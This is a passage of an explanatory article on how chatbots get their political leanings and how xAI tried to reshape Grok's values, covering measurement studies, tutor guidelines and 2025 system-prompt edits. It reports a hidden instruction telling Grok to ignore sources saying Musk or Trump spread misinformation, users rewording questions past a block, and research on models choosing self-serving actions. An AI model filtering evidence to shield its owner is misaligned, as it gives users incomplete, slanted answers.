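# xAI's Grok and the attempt to build an assistant with different values

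## How a chatbot comes by its political answers, and how they are measured

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that became SpaceXAI after his rocket company SpaceX absorbed it in 2026. Like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Grok runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one and repeats. These chatbots' answers on taxes, abortion or immigration often show a recognisable slant or avoid one in a recognisable way. An assistant's default values are the stances and manners it shows when nobody has told it which to take.

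No file inside the model lists these values, so a company that dislikes an answer cannot simply find the value behind it and correct it. The company can instead change four things: the pretraining text, the later training that turns the raw model into an assistant, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, and the pages the model fetches while it answers. These changes differ greatly in cost, speed and reach, as one contested question will show: "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?"

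### Where an answer can change

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict trillions of words from web pages, books and forums, including party programmes, economists' papers, local news and many arguments about immigration. To change the model's answers at this stage, a company has to change the mix of text by dropping some documents, repeating others or writing new ones. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the open training data of three model families and found between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the pretraining text. It also compared the stances in the data with the models' stances on eight policy issues, including restrictive migration, and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. That is a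 strong association, but it rests on eight issues, and the paper does not present it as proof that the data caused the models' stances.

Better causal evidence comes from an experiment on a different subject, deception and power-seeking by AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several mid-sized models from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behave well. On questions that offered a safe and a self-serving course of action, that model picked the self-serving one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without those documents. A gap remained after both models received the same later training. The result applies to immigration only by analogy. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that scores on tests of values depended mainly on pretraining and hardly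 changed when the share of safety examples in later training varied from zero to 60%.

A change at this stage affects every topic and every product built on the model, and it lasts. It is also slow and expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, expects the longest training runs to level off at around nine months. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the group's database to estimate that the most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers therefore don't repeat such a run to change one answer about immigration. Tice and colleagues found a shortcut, getting most of the effect by adding their documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training.

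Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write sample answers for it to imitate, and people or other models rate its attempts. Training then makes the kinds of answer that rate highly more probable. If raters follow guidelines to mark down any answer that takes sides on immigration, the assistant learns to present both sides, whereas guidelines to mark down hedging lead it to take a position.

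Researchers disagree about how much of the final slant comes from this stage. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven base models and their post-trained versions invented conflicts between two countries and made them choose which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were near neutral. After post-training, six of the seven families had moved in the direction one would expect from the maker's home country; Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. This seems to contradict Ceron and colleagues, who found that a base model's stances leaned the same way as those of its later versions. The test may explain part of the disagreement, because base models answer multiple-choice questions badly, and Bladon and Bent concede that theirs may have leanings it did not detect. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political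 Preferences in AI Systems*, found base models close to the centre on standard questionnaires but mildly left of it on three other measures, with the finished chatbots further left on all of them. One reasonable reading is that pretraining often produces a slight leaning and post-training strengthens it. Consistent with this, Ceron and colleagues found a significantly stronger stance on migration in the sample answers for post-training than in the pretraining text.

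Post-training can take little data and time. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. This takes hours rather than months. A company's full post-training is larger. Tice and colleagues, for example, followed an open model's recipe and used more than two million sample conversations. Both kinds of training change the model itself, and the change lasts until someone trains it again.

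Training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers about economics also shifted it to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday matters such as holiday plans, while a left-leaning set shifted it to the left. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports changed political answers after training only on support for certain teams. A company that adjusts its model's answers on economics might well change its answers on immigration too.

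The quickest way for a company to change a chatbot's political answers is to edit the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it puts before every conversation and that most users never see. A line such as "on immigration, give the strongest case for each side" takes a minute to write, applies from the next conversation, and stops having an effect when it is deleted. A general instruction also covers topics its author never thought of. But developers who build their own products on the model through its API usually don't get the consumer app's instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the system prompt as a real influence on Claude but not a guarantee.

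Graham and colleagues compared prompting with training directly. When they put five of their economics examples in the prompt instead of training on all 200, the answers moved in the same direction but much less. Some habits are also harder to change by instruction than others. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models for arbitrary choices and then reworded the request. One model picked the monarch whenever it was asked for a butterfly, however the request was worded, but its preference for the number 42 mostly disappeared with rewording. The preferences that survived rewording more often originated in pretraining, and better prompts removed fewer of them. Testing is needed to tell whether a model's stance on immigration would also survive rewording.

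The last place is web search. When a chatbot looks something up, the pages it fetches are added to the model's input along with the question. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added accurate but one-sided documents to the collection that four models drew on, and all four models' answers shifted toward the side the documents favoured. If most of the pages fetched for the immigration question come from groups that want less immigration, the answer may lean that way without containing a false statement. Instructing the model to be balanced helps only partly, because the instruction doesn't supply the arguments that the search left out. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) describes a related effect, in which counter-arguments placed in the conversation flipped a model's stance.

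Fetched text affects a chatbot's answers as soon as a search finds it and stops affecting them when searches no longer return it. It affects only questions that trigger a search, but these include many current political questions, including requests for voting advice. A company can change which text is fetched by re-ranking its sources, and an outsider can do so just by publishing. But slanted sources do not guarantee answers with the same slant. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that the chatbot on Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, scored left of centre on two political quizzes even though it cited a handful of conservative outlets. This may be because many of the cited articles had little to do with the question.

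### How researchers test for a lean

Most outside studies use a forced-choice questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements. The model must rate how far it agrees with each, and its answers determine its position on a map of political views. The method costs little to run and makes models easy to compare, but it works only if the model answers. Brookings repeated its demand for an answer up to five times, and Google's Gemini still refused.

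A model's measured political position is less stable than it looks. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight models in 14 languages, found that wording, language and answer format could all change the result. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stances held steady under different prompts in 118 of 216 cases and describes this as substantial consistency, but nearly half the cases were unstable. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists the tendency to agree among the hazards of the test format. A model inclined to agree will look left-wing on a test whose statements are mostly left-wing.

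Even a stable questionnaire result may not predict how a model will answer other political questions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss election questionnaire, then asked the leading ones about 48 real Swiss referenda, with summaries from the official booklets. The models agreed most with the parties of the left on the questionnaire, but with the centre on the referenda. Hedging cannot explain the difference, because both tests forced a choice. It seems to have mattered that the referenda concerned actual laws.

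Forcing a model to choose a side can make a slight lean look like a strong one. Suppose a model faces ten statements, such as "The country should admit fewer immigrants". On eight, it gives the left-wing option a probability of 55% and the right-wing option 45%; on the other two, the figures are reversed. Score a left answer −1 and a right answer +1. If the tester always records the likelier option, as happens when a model runs without randomness, the model gives eight left answers and two right ones. Its average is −0.6, which looks firmly left-wing. If each answer is instead drawn at random according to the probabilities, the expected average is −0.06. Now suppose the tester asks about the same ten issues in open questions. In eight answers the model sets out both sides and gives no verdict (0 each), in one it leans left and in one right, so the average is 0. The same model gets different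 scores because the questionnaire measures which side it favours when it must choose, while the open questions measure whether it takes a side when it doesn't have to.

A similar pattern appears in real data on gender bias. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the model with the highest bias score on closed questions had the lowest score on open ones.

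Open answers are closer to ordinary use, but they need scoring. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from charged liberal to charged conservative. One version of the question about the border includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and another begins "Our country is being invaded". A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, checks whether each answer belittles the user's view, amplifies it, offers opinions as the model's own, covers only one side or refuses without good reason. GPT-5 thinking was also one of the models tested.

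That matters more because models are not good judges of slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles left-leaning, and that they recognised 19% of far-left articles but only 2% of far-right ones. OpenAI also left web search out of its test, so a chatbot could score well and still pick up a slant from the pages it fetches.

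Testers can avoid part of this problem by comparing a model's answers to mirror-image prompts. They ask for one essay in favour of admitting fewer immigrants and another in favour of admitting more, and a grader looks for differences in effort, evidence or willingness. Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs, and xAI's soft-bias measure similarly compares the tone of two answers. In Anthropic's check, two grader models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders. Graders can agree and still be wrong if they share a blind spot, however, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but never did the task. Paired prompts can also miss a plain opinion, since a model might write both essays equally well and still say "no" when a user asks whether the country should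 admit fewer people. Where the evidence favours one side, treating both sides equally misrepresents it.

In the fourth method, members of the public judge the answers. In work described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats shared that view. Unlike the other tests, this method can show how an answer strikes the people who read it, but it does not show whether they are right. An accurate sentence can sound partisan to someone who dislikes it, and a reader will rarely notice an argument that the answer left out.

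### Three meanings of "different"

A company that promises an assistant with different values may mean that the assistant will be neutral between the parties, lean toward the other side, or agree with the company's owner.

On the immigration question, a neutral assistant sets out the case for lower and for higher numbers, and does so equally well whichever party the user votes for. OpenAI and Anthropic both say this is their aim. Anthropic says it trains the model to be even-handed and reinforces this through the system prompt. Brookings considers true neutrality unattainable, and it is certainly hard to achieve by judgment alone. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers they had written to be balanced, the model moved to the right.

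A right-leaning assistant answers that yes, the country should admit fewer immigrants. The social network Gab built its chatbot Arya to lean this way. In the Brookings test, Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question and rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20. It may appeal to some users as a correction to left-leaning rivals, but it fails the standard of neutrality in the same way they do.

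An assistant's agreement with its owner is easy to miss because the owner's views may not match either party's. A factory owner, for example, might want both tighter borders and more work visas. An assistant that shared those views would give an answer that neither party would recognise as its own. To detect the agreement, a tester has to compare the assistant's answers with the owner's recorded statements issue by issue, especially where the owner departs from the party line. A left–right average can hide it, because if half of the owner's views fall on the left and half on the right, a perfect copy scores zero and appears neutral.

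## 2023 to early 2025: the aim, the first answers and the people who trained Grok

Musk objected to the politics of chatbots before he had one of his own. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he could "turn off the woke settings". Musk wrote that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" was deadly, a remark Fortune (2023) reported when he unveiled Grok eleven months later. ("Woke" first meant alert to racial injustice; critics now use it, usually as an insult, for progressive views on race, gender and identity.) Musk was also attacking a company he had helped to found in 2015, left in 2018 and fallen out with. Over the following year, he and xAI gave several descriptions of what they wanted instead, and an assistant could meet some of them without meeting others.

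### What Musk and xAI promised

Musk posted "What we need is TruthGPT" on 17 February 2023 (reproduced in gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*). In an interview broadcast by Fox News on 17 April, he told Tucker Carlson that he would build "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". Fortune (2023) presented the plan as his answer to the liberal bias he saw in ChatGPT.

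Musk also thought that such an AI would be safer. Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (2023) quotes him saying that an AI that cares about understanding the universe might be "the best path to safety", since it would be unlikely to wipe out humans, who are an interesting part of the universe. *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (Zahn, 2023) reports his remark that the path to "AI dystopia" was "to train AI to be deceptive". The argument about extinction concerns the goals that a far more powerful system might have, and hardly bears on how a chatbot should answer a question about diversity programmes. The argument about deception bears on that question only if a politically correct answer is also dishonest. Musk's post of December 2022 had treated political correctness and dishonesty as the same thing.

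Musk announced xAI in July 2023 and promised "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not", as quoted in Rumage's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. The company's emphasis was different when it introduced its chatbot on 3 November. *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised wit, "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems turn down. xAI also wrote there that AI tools should be useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views". It had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science-fiction story, and took the name from a Robert Heinlein novel in which to "grok" something is to understand it deeply. On 4 November, Musk added that Grok was "based & loves sarcasm", using slang for speaking one's mind without caring what others think.

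In December 2023, after the first complaints, Musk explicitly promised political neutrality for the first time, writing that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

These aims call for different responses when a user asks, for example, whether vaccines cause autism. A truth-seeking assistant says they don't. An assistant that takes neutrality literally reports that people disagree. A "spicy" one answers, perhaps with a joke, where a more timid rival might decline, but being "spicy" doesn't determine which answer it gives.

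If the user asks instead whether a university should keep its diversity programme, truth is much less of a guide. Research may establish how such programmes affect admissions or graduation rates, but how much equal representation is worth compared with other goods is a question of values. On that question, an assistant aiming for neutrality has a fairly clear instruction, to set out both views, while one aiming for truth has almost none. An assistant responding to the complaint about wokeness would move away from the progressive answer, but the complaint doesn't specify how far, so the assistant could stop at the middle or go well past it.

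Seeking truth and moving away from wokeness are the same aim only if progressive-sounding answers are generally false. Musk seems to have believed something close to this, so he may have seen no conflict between them. But the people training Grok needed to know how to handle true answers that sounded progressive and conservative answers that were false.

Neutrality was also less distinctive than Musk made it sound. He accused OpenAI's programmers of "training the AI to lie" or to keep quiet on sensitive subjects. According to Oremus's *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*, OpenAI had written in February 2023 that it wanted its AI to avoid favouring any political group or taking positions on controversial topics. Musk's December promise was therefore close to OpenAI's published goal. The clearest remaining differences were that Grok made jokes and was more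 likely to answer.

### The first answers

Grok reached paying subscribers of X on 8 December 2023. Within two weeks, Musk was getting complaints from the political right, Oremus reported in the Washington Post. One X user asked whether trans women are real women, and Grok answered "yes". A widely followed account shared the screenshot and asked whether "woke programmers" had captured the chatbot. A prominent anti-vaccine influencer asked why vaccines cause autism, and Grok replied that they do not and that numerous studies had debunked the idea. Other users posted answers endorsing diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which Musk has called propaganda. The Daily Dot reported that Grok also told a user it would vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, citing climate change, healthcare and social justice.

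Screenshots are weak evidence on their own. People post the answers that annoy them, replies vary between attempts, and a user can steer a conversation before taking the screenshot. But the Post asked Grok questions itself and got the responses shown in the screenshots. The vaccine exchange is more informative than the others because the influencer had built the false claim into the question. A model that mainly told users what they wanted to hear would have agreed with it.

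Jordan Peterson, the socially conservative psychologist, had been using Grok and ChatGPT as research assistants and found Grok "near as woke as" ChatGPT. David Rozado, whose earlier tests had placed ChatGPT moderately to the left and on the libertarian side of social questions, came to a similar view after giving Grok some of the same questionnaires. One was the Political Compass, which maps results on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. Musk was responding to Rozado's chart of this result when he promised immediate action and complained that the chart "exaggerates the situation".

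Rozado partly agreed, saying that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did, but neither man disputed that it leaned left. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes Rozado's overall judgement that Grok's answers to political questions "tend to often be left of center". The blog added that the comparison with ChatGPT came with many caveats, including some about the tests. Caution about the size of the lean is justified, because a forced-choice test like the Political Compass can exaggerate a slight one.

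Musk blamed the pretraining text. "Unfortunately, the Internet (on which it is trained), is overrun with woke nonsense," he told Peterson, adding that Grok was still a beta and would improve. Rozado gave a similar explanation. He said Grok and ChatGPT had probably learned from similar collections of text, so their similar answers were unsurprising. Later research only partly supports this, because post-training can also strengthen a slant or create most of it. xAI had done some post-training of its own, which could have affected Grok's answers. In its announcement, the company had called Grok "a very early beta product" and the best it could do with two months of training.

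Neither Musk nor X told the Post what they were doing to change Grok's politics, or whether it would differ from what Musk accused OpenAI of doing.

Grok's manner, unlike its opinions, was distinctive from the first day. xAI had wanted an irreverent chatbot, and Grok was irreverent even about its owner. When Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, asked it to roast its maker, Grok called Musk "a giant man-child who can't resist a shiny new toy", as The Hindu reported. A developer can evidently make a model rude within months without moving its views on vaccines and diversity programmes far from a rival's.

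According to Rumage, SpeechMap.AI, a project that sends controversial requests to many models, also ranked Grok as the most permissive of them, with a compliance rate above 96.2%. That rate does not measure the opinions a model gives when a user asks for them.

### Grok cites OpenAI's policy

Over the weekend of 9 December 2023, an X user named Jax Winterbourne tried to get Grok to modify malware. Grok declined because the request "goes against OpenAI's use case policy". When another user wanted to report a redundant answer, Grok told him to email OpenAI's support team. OpenAI posted a screenshot of one of these exchanges with the comment "We have a lot in common". Musk replied that OpenAI had scraped X's data for its own training and "ought to know".

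Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, gave the company's explanation, which The Daily Dot prints in full. He wrote that the web is full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok on a large amount of web data. He called the discovery "a huge surprise" and said that the problem was very rare, that xAI would remove it from later versions, and that nobody had used OpenAI's code to make Grok.

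This account is plausible. By then people had been posting ChatGPT conversations for a year. A model trained to predict text will encounter requests for harmful software followed by a polite paragraph about OpenAI's policy, and will learn that such a paragraph is likely to follow similar requests. It can learn this without any information about which company made it. xAI had acknowledged a similar risk a month earlier, when its launch announcement said it could not rule out having accidentally trained Grok on the benchmark questions used to test it, since these are on the web. As a check, xAI gave Grok a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics that had appeared after the company collected its training data, and Grok scored 59%.

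The borrowed sentence was a refusal, which xAI had advertised Grok as avoiding. A refusal expresses a judgement about what an assistant should do, so Grok had evidently picked up one of ChatGPT's default values along with the words. Readers could trace the sentence because it named OpenAI, but they could not trace an opinion about diversity programmes that way. Some of the similarity between the two chatbots' political answers may therefore have the same origin, though how much cannot be estimated from this episode.

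Many observers doubted at the time that the copying was an accident, and Musk's testimony in 2026 gave them more reason to. On 30 April, during the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyers asked him about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that he conceded xAI had done this to some extent. TechRound, citing the New York Times, reports that he first replied that AI companies generally distil one another and then that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology. Bernama's *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026), from the German news agency dpa, reports the same admission. Musk later told the court that it was standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI". Validation can mean only checking one model's answers against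 another's, which need not change either model, whereas distillation changes the model being trained.

The admission does not refute Babuschkin, because Musk did not say which version of Grok he meant. xAI could have collected ChatGPT's answers by accident in 2023 and on purpose later. But Babuschkin ruled out only the use of OpenAI's code, and distillation requires only answers from OpenAI's models. If xAI did deliberately train some version of Grok on those answers, then a company founded to escape ChatGPT's values was training its own model on ChatGPT's output. How much of those values Grok picked up would depend on which answers xAI used. A few hundred thousand solutions to programming problems would teach a model less about politics than the same number of replies to questions about society, although Graham and colleagues' experiment with economics questions suggests that training on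 one subject can alter answers on others.

### What xAI told its raters

Musk's December 2023 explanation of Grok's answers implied that changing them would require different pretraining text, which would be very expensive. Using human raters was a cheaper option. xAI employed people it called AI tutors to write and judge answers for post-training, and had already described human feedback as "essential" in its launch announcement. In February 2025 Business Insider reported on the instructions xAI gave the tutors.

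xAI's onboarding documents told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", the latter being the practice of shunning people or driving them from their jobs over offensive views. Two further rules appear in the summary by CBS News. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". It should also avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

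Both rules are defensible, and most AI developers would probably accept them, but a tutor reviewing an answer has to decide which one applies. On vaccines and autism, the rule against false balance clearly applies, and Grok's much-criticised reply of 2023 passes. On whether a film studio should have a diversity quota, tutors will disagree about whether there are two reasonable sides. Because they have also been told to watch for woke ideology, those who are undecided have a reason to suspect the more progressive answer.

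The reported examples point that way. Rumage writes that tutors were to challenge responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. When Grok answered that a diversity quota at Disney could support "meaningful representation", employees flagged the response as a breach of its principles. Grok's claim was only that a quota could serve a purpose, and a neutral survey of the arguments would have to include that point. Whether the flag was fair depends on the rest of the response, particularly whether it gave any of the objections.

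*Grok AI*, in the newsletter The Pratt Perspective, summarises the same report at second hand and gives a fuller but less reliable list. According to it, xAI told tutors that the answer on racism against white people was "a hard yes". This resembles the exchange about trans women that had annoyed Grok's conservative users. Much of the disagreement in both cases is about what a word means. The "yes" will seem obvious to people who define racism as prejudice against anyone for their race, but people who define it as a system of power that disadvantages minorities will reject it. A flat yes relies on one definition without stating it, whichever side the answer pleases.

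The newsletter also lists racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism among "social phobias" that Grok was to avoid unless a user raised them. A model could follow this rule perfectly without changing its answers to questions about these subjects. The usual political questionnaires would miss the effect because they include such questions.

One worker told Business Insider that the tutors seemed to be training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT", after Trump's slogan, Make America Great Again. The remark is evidence of how the instructions struck someone who had to apply them, but not of how Grok turned out, because a tutor sees individual answers and a rubric and can't see how much the ratings affect the finished model.

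xAI's case has to rest mainly on what it had said in public. It had promised a tool for people of all political views and then, through Musk, a shift toward neutrality. If Grok started out left of centre, instructions that concentrate on left-leaning answers are a reasonable way to bring it back. Raters who share a model's assumptions may not notice them unless somebody tells them to look, and the rule against imposing opinions would, if tutors took it seriously, restrain a rightward tilt as well. The objection is that the published accounts name no counterpart on the right for tutors to watch for. A one-sided correction has no natural end. Once Grok had reached the centre, a tutor who kept following the instruction would go on marking down progressive answers and letting conservative ones through.

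Examples with the politics reversed would show which description fits better. If tutors had flagged an answer that said a ban on diversity quotas could support "meaningful fairness" and gave as little of the opposing view, the rule would look like one against taking sides. None of the reported examples is like this, but reporters naturally chose the striking ones.

### How a rating changes the model

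Developers can use ratings in more than one way. In a common method, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, then learns from many such choices to give any answer a score. The gap between two scores is meant to match how often raters prefer one answer to the other. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the standard formula is

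probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of about 1.1 means that raters choose A three times in four.

The developer next trains the chatbot itself to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, models tend to produce odd answers that score well but read badly. Engineers choose the penalty's strength, usually written β. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. The weaker the penalty, the more the scores change the model's behaviour.

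A hypothetical example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose Grok approves of the Disney quota in 90 answers out of 100 and criticises it in the other 10. Tutors following the guidelines prefer the critical answer three times in four, which gives it a score advantage of about 1.1. With β at 1, the odds of a critical answer triple from 1:9 to 1:3, so Grok criticises the quota in 25% of its answers. With the same ratings but β at 4, it does so in about 13%, and few users would notice any difference. With β at 0.25, the odds grow 81-fold, and Grok criticises the quota in 90% of its answers.

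Raters who disagree can also cancel each other out. If half the tutors choose the critical answer nine times in ten, and the other half, who dislike the guidelines, choose it one time in ten, the average is 50%. The two answers then get equal scores, so the ratings don't move the model toward either one.

xAI has not disclosed the figures that would settle any of this for Grok: the strength of the penalty, the share of ratings that concerned politics, or which versions of the model the ratings reached. A small share would not prove that the effect was small, given that 200 economics answers were enough to shift GPT-4.1. Nor does a guideline need a large staff to take effect. As CBS News notes, developers can have AI systems apply the same manual in place of human reviewers, and xAI had written in 2023 that it wanted its models to help it make the most of its tutors' time. A sentence about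 woke ideology in a document for new employees could in principle reach the model through a few hundred human judgements, through millions of automated ones, or hardly at all.

### Grok in early 2025

Fourteen months after Musk promised immediate action, Grok's answers had changed less than he had implied they would, and the tutors' training had not given it a favourable view of him. In January 2025 it told users who asked that Musk was not a good person. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that its reasons ranged from spreading misinformation to labour practices at his companies.

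Musk presented a new model, Grok 3, in a livestream on 17 February 2025 and said that it would favour truth over "political correctness". Journalists at Axios spent a day asking it provocative questions. *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (Axios, 2025) reported that the wording was edgier at times but the answers were "more mainstream than not". In some cases Grok 3 was more willing to entertain both sides where other chatbots gave a definite answer. A week after the livestream, Fortune (2025) asked Grok about Musk and disinformation. It replied that Musk did amplify disinformation, though he was "not the top dog in some grand disinformation scheme".

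Rozado retested the leading models on four political questionnaires after Grok 3 appeared. They still came out left of centre, but Grok 3 was closer to the centre on average than the others, and the difference was clearer when he combined the four tests. This is the best early sign that Grok's political answers had shifted, and it fits the observation by Axios. Grok 3 may have held more moderate positions, or it may have chosen the milder options more often because its trainers had rewarded answers that found merit on both sides. An average score cannot show which. Rozado describes such questionnaires as only one way of looking at a model's preferences.

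The tutors' work may have moved Grok 3 closer to the centre, and Business Insider reported on it in the same month the model appeared. But xAI had also built a new, larger model and trained it on different text. In 2024 it had added X users' posts to Grok's training data, Rumage notes, and X had by then become more welcoming to the right. Either change could have moved Grok 3 closer to the centre without the guidelines, and nobody outside the company has been able to test them one at a time.

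### Who built and trained Grok

The suspicion about "woke programmers" in December 2023 wasn't based on evidence about any particular programmer, but xAI did recruit from the companies whose products it wanted Grok to differ from. Its twelve founders included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and it hired more engineers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and universities. The connection was awkward enough that in February 2025 xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee for a disputed change to Grok's instructions, Fortune reported.

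Staff could carry habits from one company to another without intending to. An engineer who has built a rating system at one laboratory will probably build a similar one at the next, with similar ideas about what makes an answer helpful and which requests an assistant should decline. People who have learned to regard a certain tone as professional may stop noticing that it is a choice. Bladon and Bent found that post-training tended to push models toward the side one would expect from their maker's country. This suggests that the setting in which people do this work can affect the result, although their test concerned invented conflicts between countries.

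The founders' departures are a weak test of this idea. If people from rival laboratories had kept Grok close to the industry's usual values, its answers should have moved away from those values after they left. Six of the twelve founders had gone by February 2026, five of them since the start of 2025. The last two of the six, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in the month when SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI. But xAI was changing Grok's system prompt and releasing new models over the same period, so a shift in Grok's answers would have several possible causes. The founders who left in 2026 had also had more than two years to set up the methods that their successors inherited.

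Change was faster among the tutors. Al-Sibai reports in *Elon Musk Appears to Now Be Firing the People Behind Grok* that they were xAI's largest team, with about 1,500 workers and contractors, and that the company's careers page offered $35 to $65 an hour. In early September 2025 xAI cut off the accounts of at least nine senior people who ran the operation, and supervisors began calling tutors in one by one to ask what they had worked on and what value they added.

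On the evening of Friday 12 September, xAI dismissed at least 500 of the tutors, according to a Business Insider report cited in Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). Within hours, membership of the team's chat channel fell from more than 1,500 to just above 1,000, a drop of about a third. "We no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions," xAI wrote in an email quoted in The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The workers lost access to xAI's systems at once and were to be paid until their contracts ended on 30 November, according to Engadget.

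xAI's public answer was that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, and it advertised for people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This is a sensible plan for a company that wants a model to get better at physics, where an expert can tell a correct derivation from a wrong one. It leaves open who would judge the answers about diversity quotas. A generalist is the natural person to do so, and xAI had just dismissed most of its generalists. It may have given the task to the few who remained, handed it to AI graders working from the same guidelines, or decided that it needed less of it.

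The layoff did not immediately undo the tutors' work, because the effects of post-training remain after the raters leave. The company can also keep their ratings and use them for the next version. Familiar answers from Grok in October 2025 could therefore have reflected the judgements of people who no longer worked there.

SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor in August 2026 for $60 billion. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) cites a report by The Information, based on five anonymous sources, that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had "fallen behind". SpaceX's AI group also laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. These later changes have little to do with how Grok answers political questions, but they show that the company was focused on writing software and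 catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Shared staff therefore remain a possible cause of shared values, as do the similar web text that Rozado pointed to and the ChatGPT answers that xAI admitted to absorbing. Any of the three could make Grok resemble ChatGPT, so the resemblance alone is not enough to distinguish between them. Isolating the influence of the staff would require giving the same base model and guidelines to two teams, one from the established laboratories and one from elsewhere, and comparing the assistants they produced.

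## February to May 2025: the first disputed changes to the system prompt

The tutors' ratings could change Grok only through another round of training. Twice in the week after Grok 3's launch, someone at xAI edited the system prompt instead to get a faster result.

xAI made the first edit after Grok 3 gave embarrassing answers about the death penalty. When users asked who in the United States deserved it, Grok named Donald Trump. Deccan Herald's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok names Tesla CEO, Donald Trump* (2025) reports that Grok cited the Capitol riot, his attempts to overturn the 2020 election, and allegations of fraud and sexual misconduct. The Verge then asked who deserved the death penalty based only on their influence over public discourse and technology, and Grok named Musk. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who had explained the OpenAI refusals in 2023, called this a "really terrible and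 bad failure".

xAI added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Grok now answered, "As an AI, I am not allowed to make that choice." But users who reworded the question still got names, The Insider reports. The new line had blocked one form of the question and left alone whatever made Grok pick those two men.

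### The instruction about misinformation

The second edit also concerned Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Over the weekend of 22 February, X users asked Grok 3 to name the biggest spreader of misinformation on X and to show its reasoning. Grok 3 could display its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it replies, and users found in it an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits screenshots of the instruction to an X user who posts about AI and law under the name Wyatt Walls.

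The line was part of Grok's search instructions, so it limited which fetched pages Grok could use but could not remove what the model had learned in training. Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title, according to a Business Insider report quoted by Reason (2025), and Walls briefly got it to lecture both men, with profanity, about their posts.

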